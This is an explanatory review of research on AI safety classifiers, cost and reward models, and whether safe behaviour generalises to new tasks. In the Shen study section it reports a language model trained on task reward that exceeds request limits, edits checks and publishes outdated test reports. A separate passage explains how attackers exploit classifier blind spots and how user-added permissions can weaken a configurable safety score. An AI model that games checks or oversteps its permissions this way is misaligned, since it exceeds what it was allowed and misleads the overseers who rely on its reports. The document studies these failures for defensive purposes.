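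The confidence loss hardly affected F1 but made it easier to decide which cases to send to a person. Pham and colleagues set a threshold meant to let the guardrail handle at least 80% of cases without human review. On the new benchmarks, UniGuard handled 73% to 78%. Without the confidence loss, the model handled only 34% to 42%, though it was more accurate on those. A team with enough reviewers might accept the extra work for that accuracy, but it couldn't have predicted the workload from the familiar data.

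### From text to images

Images change the input more radically because a text-only cost model cannot process them. *Safe RLHF-V* reuses the method of Safe RLHF but trains new reward and cost models on a new dataset, BeaverTails-V. Both models start from LLaVA-1.5-7B, which reads images and text. The paper shows that retraining works but not that it was necessary, since the researchers did not test a text cost model on, for example, written descriptions of the images.

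Text alone would probably be insufficient. Removing the images from BeaverTails-V prompts reduced the share of unsafe responses from 56.5% to 34.9% for LLaVA and from 27.6% to 3.6% for Qwen2-VL, so much of the danger depended on the images. People also found these cases harder to label consistently because they looked at different parts of an image, so the dataset grades harm as minor, moderate or severe instead of using only a yes-or-no label.

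The safety component (the cost model) needed more data than the helpfulness component (the reward model). With 5,000 comparisons, the new reward model picked the more helpful response 82.2% of the time, while the cost model reached 54.5%, barely better than guessing. The cost model reached 79.3% with 15,000 comparisons, and doubling that number added about one percentage point. A developer with a small labeling budget for a new format should probably spend most of it on safety.

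The same dataset provides one of the few direct comparisons of missed harms and false alarms. All three classifiers in the table judge images and text together.

| Classifier | Harmful cases missed | Harmless cases flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | 16% | 71% |
| Beaver-Guard-V, two labels | 7% | 47% |
| Beaver-Guard-V, graded labels | 13% | 20% |

Llama Guard 3 Vision had respectable recall, but it also flagged most of the harmless cases. The graded labels cut false alarms by more than half but nearly doubled the misses. Beaver-Guard-V was trained on the same dataset, so the gap between it and Llama Guard would probably be smaller on other datasets.

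Policies trained with the new cost model behaved more safely. The team trained three image-reading models and compared each with its original version on five benchmarks. GPT-4o, acting as judge, preferred the trained version for both safety and helpfulness in all 15 comparisons, with win rates from 53% to 87%. Unlike the classifier results, win rates don't show how many harmful answers or needless refusals remained.

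### Attacks

Attackers look for inputs that the classifier scores incorrectly, so average accuracy overstates the protection. The graded version of Beaver-Guard-V misses 13% of harmful responses. If its mistakes on different attempts were independent, at least one of ten harmful responses would get through about 75% of the time. Real mistakes are unlikely to be independent, because an attacker who finds a weakness can use it repeatedly, and the classifier may catch every attempt on a topic it handles well.

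Filtering can still help if the system can answer again after a rejection. In *Safe RLHF-V*, Beaver-Guard-V rejects an unsafe response, the model writes a new one, and the process repeats. Five rounds improved safety by 40.9% on average. However, each round also adds a chance that the classifier will reject a good answer, which is a serious problem if it flags 20% of harmless cases.

Evidence about attacks on configurable scores is limited. CSRM reached an F1 of 95.3% on WildGuardMix, a dataset of ordinary and adversarial prompts, compared with 95.0% for Llama Guard, but CSRM had trained on other examples from the same dataset. UniGuard's training conversations include attempts to approach a forbidden subject gradually or get round an earlier refusal. The data also contain safe conversations for each tactic, which should discourage the model from flagging every conversation of that type.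 Pham and colleagues give no results for individual tactics. The HarmBench comparison between RAD and Safe RLHF measured how trained policies respond to attacks, so it provides no accuracy figure for the cost model.

If a product lets users add text to the written configuration, they could weaken the score, because a contradictory permission cancels much of a prohibition's effect on CSRM. Developers can prevent this by keeping the rules in a part of the input that only they can edit, though CSRM still reads whatever the user wrote in the conversation.

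### Does benchmark accuracy predict a safe policy?

Reward model benchmarks test both kinds of error but often combine them in one score, as the safety category of *RewardBench* (2024) does. In the ENCORE experiments, one reward model was about twice as accurate on requests that a chatbot should refuse as on harmless ones. Its overall safety score hid this difference.

A high score may also be of little use in predicting how well a reward model works in training. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top reward models, those with better RewardBench scores tended to produce worse results after RLHF. That study and the RewardBench 2 experiments by Malik and colleagues both concern general quality, and neither isolates the safety of the trained policy.

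CSRM comes closest to testing that link. Jiang and colleagues used it to train Mistral-7B, a small chatbot with little safety training, on the five CoSApien configurations. For comparison, they trained the same chatbot with scores from Llama Guard and from CSRM's starting model. In every case, the reward was the safety score multiplied by a helpfulness score.

They tried two training methods. Reward distillation generates 100 responses to each prompt in advance, pairs some of the best with some of the worst, and trains the policy to match the differences in reward. Reinforcement learning instead scores new responses as the policy changes. The table gives averages over the five configurations, with safety scored out of 1 and helpfulness out of 5.

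| Source of the safety score | Distillation: safety | Distillation: helpfulness | RL: safety | RL: helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.70 | 4.83 | 0.73 | 4.44 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.87 | 4.12 | 0.90 | 3.61 |
| CSRM | 0.88 | 4.30 | 0.81 | 4.80 |

With distillation, CSRM gave slightly better safety than its starting model and more helpful answers. With reinforcement learning, it gave much more helpful answers but less safe ones, and this was true in all five configurations. For the Arab publisher, safety fell from 0.92 to 0.77. Yet CSRM was by far the more accurate of the two on CoSApien, with an F1 of 94.6% against 81.4%. (Llama Guard's reinforcement learning results are identical in two configurations, probably through a copying error, so its averages are less certain.)

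Jiang and colleagues emphasise a combined measure of safety and helpfulness, on which CSRM came first in every configuration with both methods. They attribute this to the starting model, which they say is too cautious and drives the policy towards refusals. That fits the low helpfulness score of 3.61, and it means part of the starting model's safety advantage came from refusing things the rules allowed. But a combined measure, like a weighted sum, lets helpfulness offset harm, so a publisher with strict rules would have reason to prefer the safer policy.

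Multiplying the safety and helpfulness scores may have contributed to the problem, because an answer can be correctly labelled unsafe without scoring low enough to make the policy avoid it. In the test with contradictory rules, CSRM's average score for violent responses under a plain prohibition was −1.38, which corresponds to a 20% chance of "safe". If helpfulness runs from 1 to 5, a forbidden answer with a safety score of 0.2 and full marks for helpfulness gets a reward of 1, the same as a perfectly safe refusal rated 1 for helpfulness.

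The policy may also have learned to exploit CSRM's mistakes. The CoSApien accuracy figures come from responses that Mistral-7B wrote before reinforcement learning changed how it writes. Jiang and colleagues did not test for this exploitation specifically. They could do so by having people label responses from the finished policy and comparing CSRM's misses and false alarms with those on the original responses. A rise in misses would mean that the score became less accurate during training. Otherwise, the problem would be how the reward combined safety with helpfulness.

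## Safe behaviour on tasks not seen in training

A developer can use a safety score to train a policy on each new task, but this takes time, and the policy may cause harm during training. Training one policy on many tasks and telling it which one to do is more convenient, but this relies on the policy staying safe when the task is unfamiliar. Several experiments from 2026 test whether it does, and they show that a policy can perform a new task well but unsafely.

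### Imitating a safe teacher

*Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (Slutzky, Slor and colleagues, 2026) argues that the failure comes partly from safety itself, not only from current training methods. At each step, an agent receives an observation and chooses an action based on the history so far and a description of the task, θ. The reward also depends on θ. The paper considers two safety requirements. Risk avoidance means never entering a set of banned states, such as the airspace over an airport. Risk handling means keeping the reward high despite disturbances within known limits, such as a gust of wind.

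Each student agent learns by imitating a teacher on a set of training tasks. In each experiment, one student copies a teacher that ignores safety, and another copies a teacher that respects it. Slutzky and colleagues then give each student and its teacher the same inputs on new tasks and measure how far apart their actions are. They don't compare rewards, because a safety requirement changes how much reward is attainable.

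### Why the safe solution can be harder to predict

The theory covers a simple case, in which the state x is a list of numbers that changes by the rule

x_next = A·x + B·u + D·w

Here u is the agent's action and w is a disturbance. The matrix A describes how much of the current state persists, and B and D describe the effects of the action and the disturbance. The reward at each step is

−xᵀQx − uᵀRu

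which penalises deviations from zero and effort. The matrix Q defines the task, since it sets how much each deviation matters.

If the disturbances are random and average out to zero, the best action is K_unsafe(Q)·x, where K_unsafe(Q) is a matrix that depends on the task Q. The safe agent must do as well as possible against the most damaging disturbance of limited total strength. Its best action has the same form, K_safe(Q)·x, with a different matrix. An agent that can handle any task has to learn the whole function from Q to K.

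How hard that is depends partly on how quickly K changes with Q. The Lipschitz constant measures the fastest change:

Lip(K) = the largest value of |K(Q₁) − K(Q₂)| / |Q₁ − Q₂| over all pairs of tasks

When the constant is small, the solution to a new task is close to the solutions of similar training tasks. The learner needs more closely spaced examples when the constant is large, because similar tasks may then need quite different solutions.

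The main theorem states that

Lip(K_safe) ≥ α³ / [‖A‖ · (2 + 4‖B‖²‖R⁻¹‖)] · Lip(K_unsafe)

where ‖·‖ is the most that a matrix can stretch a vector. The number α lies between 0 and 1. It is close to 1 if the direction in which the state persists longest is also the one where actions have the most effect and cost the least. The proof finds an upper limit for Lip(K_unsafe) and a lower limit for Lip(K_safe), then compares them. It requires deviations to die away fast enough, and it assumes that the four matrices are symmetric and act along the same set of directions.

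The fraction grows without bound as ‖A‖ approaches 0, but it can also be less than 1, in which case the theorem doesn't show that safety is harder. In one set of the paper's simulations, ‖B‖ is 0.5, ‖R⁻¹‖ is 1 and α is 0.9, so the fraction equals 0.243/‖A‖. It is 4.9 when ‖A‖ is 0.05 and below 1 when ‖A‖ exceeds 0.243. In the simulations, the estimated constant was consistently larger for the safe controller, even in random systems that didn't meet the theorem's conditions.

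A system with one dimension helps to explain the difference. Suppose a fraction a of any deviation survives to the next step, the agent pushes back with force kx, and B and R are both 1. For a small penalty q on deviations, the best values of k are

ordinary: k ≈ aq / (1 − a²)  and  safe: k = q / (1 − a)

With a = 0.1, raising q from 0.01 to 0.05 raises the ordinary k from 0.001 to 0.005 and the safe k from 0.011 to 0.056, an increase more than ten times as large. Random shocks are unpredictable, so a correction only removes the tenth of the last deviation that would have remained. The worst disturbance is a long, steady push in one direction, so a correction also offsets the next push. This justifies much more effort, and how much depends strongly on q.

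Obstacles may be another reason, which the theorem doesn't cover. If a drone's destination moves slightly, the direct route hardly changes, but the shortest safe route may switch from the left of a building to the right.

The Lipschitz constant is an indirect measure of difficulty, because one steep region can make it large even if the function is smooth everywhere else. Slutzky and colleagues therefore also trained neural networks to predict K from Q for ten-dimensional systems, using 64,000 training tasks. On 16,000 new tasks, the squared error relative to the size of the correct answer was 12.7% for the safe controller and 0.14% for the ordinary one. The network that learned the safe controller had the lower error on the training tasks, so a poor fit in training can't explain the gap.

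### A quadcopter and a customer database

The second experiment used a simulated miniature quadcopter, which had two seconds to fly to a given point. One safe teacher avoided 25 forbidden cubes placed at random. Another learned to cope with an opponent that pushed the quadcopter with a force of up to 20% of its weight. A third teacher ignored both dangers. The students were smaller networks that learned from flights to 30 destinations and were tested on ten others.

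In the third experiment, a small language model, Llama 3.2 1B, operated a customer database through a web browser. GPT-5.2 was its teacher, either with or without seven safety rules in its instructions. For example, the rules required GPT-5.2 to notify the user before saving personal data and to warn the user before entering a phone number that didn't have exactly ten digits. The student trained on 24 of 30 types of task, such as creating an account with a name and an email address, and was tested on the other six.

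For the quadcopter, the table gives the squared difference between the student's and the teacher's commands, relative to the size of the teacher's commands. For the database, it gives the share of actions that did not exactly match the teacher's. The errors on training tasks come from runs the students had not seen.

| Agent | Teacher | Error, training tasks | Error, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
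| Quadcopter | Ignores safety | 0.003% | 0.25% |
| | Avoids cubes | 0.006% | 1.45% |
| | Withstands pushes | 0.007% | 1.94% |
| Customer database | Ignores safety | 15.8% | 16.9% |
| | Follows safety rules | 16.5% | 25.9% |

On training tasks, copying a safe teacher was about as easy as copying an unsafe one. On new destinations, the error was six to eight times as large with a safe teacher as with an unsafe one. In the database, moving to new tasks added about nine percentage points to the error with the safe teacher and one with the unsafe teacher.

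These errors measure how far the student's behaviour differs from the teacher's, not how dangerous it is. A quadcopter that flies unusually wide around a cube is safe but has a large error, while one that clips a corner may have a small error. In the database, the student's action had to match the teacher's text exactly, so a correct warning in different words counted as a mistake. The safe teacher wrote many more messages to the user, which may explain some of the gap. Slutzky and colleagues had programs that could check each run against the safety rules, but they report only imitation errors, so it is unclear how many more rules the student broke on new tasks.

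The students also had to infer the rules. The quadcopter's network received the quadcopter's state and destination but not the positions of the cubes, and the language model never received the seven rules. A student given the rules might have generalised better.

### Copying behaviour and optimising a score

In all three experiments, the safety requirement stayed the same when the task changed. The cubes stayed in place when the destination changed, and a phone number still needed ten digits. Only the actions that satisfied the requirement were different. The results therefore suggest that safe behaviour is hard to predict for a new task, but they don't show that a safety score becomes less accurate on new tasks.

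The same experiments suggest that a score might transfer better to new tasks. In the theoretical setting, a standard numerical method can calculate the safe controller for any new Q from the unchanged worst-case criterion, without examples of similar tasks. The quadcopter teacher that avoided cubes trained with the same penalty for all 40 destinations, including the ten left out of the student's training.

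This is only weak evidence, because the researchers wrote the penalty themselves from the known positions of the cubes. A penalty learned from preferences could be wrong in places that matter only on the new task, and a policy trained against it would tend to find them. The teacher also practised on the ten destinations, which the student had to fly to without practice. To test a learned safety score, a developer would have to freeze it, train a policy with it on a new task and count the violations. Researchers have done this when transferring learned constraints between simulated robots, with mixed results. Lin and Brown's method mixes the two approaches by reusing safe skills but learning on the new task how to combine them.

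An agent that must act on a new request immediately has no time to train on a score, even one that transfers perfectly. A developer could instead use the score to block unsafe actions as the agent proposes them, as *SafeCoEvo* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) does with a separately trained safety judge. Without such a check, safety depends on what the policy learned from other tasks.

### What a task reward teaches

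*Shortcuts and Boundaries* (Shen, 2026) studies policies that learn from their own attempts instead of a teacher's. Qwen3.5-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters, used software tools to do simulated office tasks under rules stated in its instructions. In each conflict task, the model could reach the goal within the rules, but it could earn more reward by breaking them than by any permitted approach. Some tasks, for example, asked the model to complete computing jobs using its own machine and an external service with a request limit, and it could complete more jobs by exceeding that limit.

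Training on the task reward raised the average value of completed work on these jobs from 0.68 to 0.91 out of 1, but it also raised the share of attempts that broke the rule by exceeding the limit from 27% to 75%. This differs from overoptimisation of a faulty score because the reward measured the work correctly. However, the reward didn't take permission into account.

In another task, the model had to repair software and publish a test report, and the reward depended on the report. After training, it broke the rules in all 48 attempts by changing the checks or publishing outdated reports, compared with one in 48 before training. Actual repair progress, measured with broader permissions, fell from 0.93 to 0.21. Evaluating the real work would have exposed the problem in this task, but would have shown only improvement in the computing task.

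Mixing in tasks without a conflict slowed the damage but did not prevent it. After equal amounts of training, a model trained with conflicts in 25% of its tasks committed profitable violations in 19% of attempts at the computing task, compared with 81% for a model trained with conflicts in every task. A violation counts as profitable if the attempt earned more than the best permitted result. With further training, the first model's rate reached 98%.

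### Prevention and repair

The remedy that Shen tested is simple:

task reward − λ · (1 if the attempt broke any rule, otherwise 0)

with λ set to 1. Like any penalty added to a reward, it works only if it exceeds the extra reward from breaking the rule. Programs that read the record of each attempt decide whether it broke a rule, so the penalty doesn't have the errors of a learned cost model.

With the penalty included from the start, only 8% of attempts at the computing task exceeded the limit, and none of these violations was profitable. When the model received a larger allowance, it completed more work than the untrained model, with an average value of 0.97 compared with 0.83, so it had not simply learned to use the service less. In one pair of runs, it made 9 requests under the small allowance and 17 under the large one.

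Repairing a model that had already learned to break the rules was much harder than prevention. Shen took a model trained on the task reward and continued its training with or without the penalty. On the computing task, 71% of attempts still broke the rules with the penalty, compared with 92% without it. On a budgeting task, in which the model allocates resources over several periods, the figures were 65% and 90%. The penalty barely reduced permitted work, but most attempts remained unsafe. The prevention and repair experiments used different test cases and amounts of training, so the exact gap between their results isn't meaningful, but a developer would clearly do better to include the penalty from the beginning.

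### How far the safety training carried

Shen then tested the policies on unfamiliar tasks and permissions without further training. The table shows the share of attempts that broke a rule. The policies had trained on the budgeting and computing tasks in the first four rows, but only on repairing and testing software in the last row.

| Test | Before training | Task reward only | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
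| Computing jobs, familiar type of limit | 27% | 75% | 8% |
| Computing jobs, separate limit for each account | 34% | 81% | 16% |
| Product release, evidence rules change midway | 33% | 47% | 11% |
| Product release, permissions also change | 58% | 55% | 44% |
| Budgeting, after training on software repair | 63% | 74% | 63% |

The safety training carried over best when the new rule resembled the old one. In training, the limit applied to the total number of requests. When each account had its own limit instead, a model could stay under the total and still break the rule, but the model trained with the penalty usually respected the new limits. It also handled new allowances and different wordings. Across 288 attempts of this kind, it committed one profitable violation, compared with 135 for the model trained on the task reward alone and 10 for the untrained model.

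The third row is the most encouraging because the task itself is different. The model has to process data and publish the result with a valid test report and approval. Partway through, the owner changes the rules for valid evidence, so a report that passed earlier no longer counts. All three models completed the required work, so someone inspecting only the finished product would have rated them equally. But the model trained with the penalty was much more likely to renew its evidence before publishing.

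The benefit shrank when the owner also withdrew permission to use an outside company and later restored it for only some of the data. The model trained with the penalty still broke a rule in 44% of attempts. Even when the underlying rules stayed the same, the model completed 88% of attempts safely when the release task concerned a warehouse but only 46% when it concerned public services.

In the last row, training with the penalty left the overall violation rate unchanged from before training, and profitable violations fell only slightly, from 32% to 27%. The penalty therefore seems mostly to have prevented harm that task training would otherwise have done. Shen compares the penalty mainly with training on the task reward alone, which makes the evidence for transferred protection look clearer than it is.

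These results are more hopeful than those of Slutzky and colleagues, but several differences between the studies could explain this. Shen's model was given the rules for every task, learned from the consequences of its own actions, and was evaluated on its violations. The student models in the other study had to infer the rules from examples and were evaluated on how closely they copied a teacher. Shen also used only one trained policy of each kind in each comparison, so it is unclear how much the results would vary if training were repeated.

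Neither study froze a learned safety score and trained a new policy against it. Shen's tasks would suit that experiment because the programs provide correct labels. A researcher could train a cost model on labelled attempts at the budgeting and computing tasks, freeze it, and use it as the penalty when training a policy for product releases. Training a second policy with the programs' own penalty would show how safe a policy could be with correct labels. If the first policy broke more rules than the second, the researcher could use the programs to check whether the cost model made new errors in labelling the first policy's attempts.

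### Carrying safety over as an adapter

Fine-tuning a model for a new task can weaken its safety training, even if the new data are harmless. *SafeGene* (Wang, Kou and colleagues, 2026) proposes to repair this by transferring parameters instead of a reward. The method prepares a set of weight changes once, then adds it to each later version of the same model.

They start with a safe model and make a copy whose safety they deliberately weaken. They then train an adapter, a small set of additional weights in each layer, to make the weakened copy respond to harmful requests as the safe model does. Further training examples help to keep its answers to harmless requests unchanged. Not every layer is useful, so the method ranks the layers by

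c = max(0, average activity on harmful inputs − γ · average activity on harmless ones)

where γ sets how strongly activity on harmless inputs counts against a layer. It keeps the adapter weights only for the highest-ranked layers, 70% of the total in the best-performing version.

When a developer fine-tunes the model for a new task, the adapter is added to each selected layer as

new weights = fine-tuned weights + α · adapter weights

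Training on a few examples then adjusts only α, a single number per layer. It starts at 1, and the loss penalizes large changes from that value.

Wang and colleagues tested the adapter on five models, each fine-tuned for four tasks such as sorting news articles and judging the sentiment of film reviews. Fine-tuning raised the average share of harmful requests that succeeded from 32.2% to 39.9%. Adding the adapter lowered it to 28.4%, and accuracy on the new tasks stayed at 90.1%. The improvement ranged from 4 points on Llama 3 8B to 22 points on Qwen2.5-1.5B.

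Most of the benefit came from the adapter, not from adjusting α. On one safety benchmark, the success rate for Qwen2.5-7B after fine-tuning was 49.6%. The adapter lowered this to 36.0% with every α fixed at 1, and to 34.6% with α adjusted. The same weights therefore worked almost unchanged across all four tasks, which is good evidence that they can be reused.

The absolute level of safety is much less certain. The main results rely on a classifier trained on BeaverTails, which labelled about 43% of attacks on the fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B as successful without the adapter and 32% with it. With Qwen3.5-Flash as a second judge, the rates were 3.3% (80 of 2,400 responses) without the adapter and 0.5% (11 of 2,400) with it. Both judges' rates fell with the adapter, but the classifier's were more than ten times higher. Wang and colleagues also note that developers should check for needless refusals,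 which accuracy at sorting news articles doesn't measure.

These experiments varied the fine-tuning task but always tested safety with single harmful text requests. A company that adapts a model to give medical advice would also need to know whether it recommends dangerous doses, and an adapter trained to refuse requests for weapons may have no effect on that. The adapter also works only with models that have a compatible architecture and, like MOSAIC's control tokens, produces no safety score.
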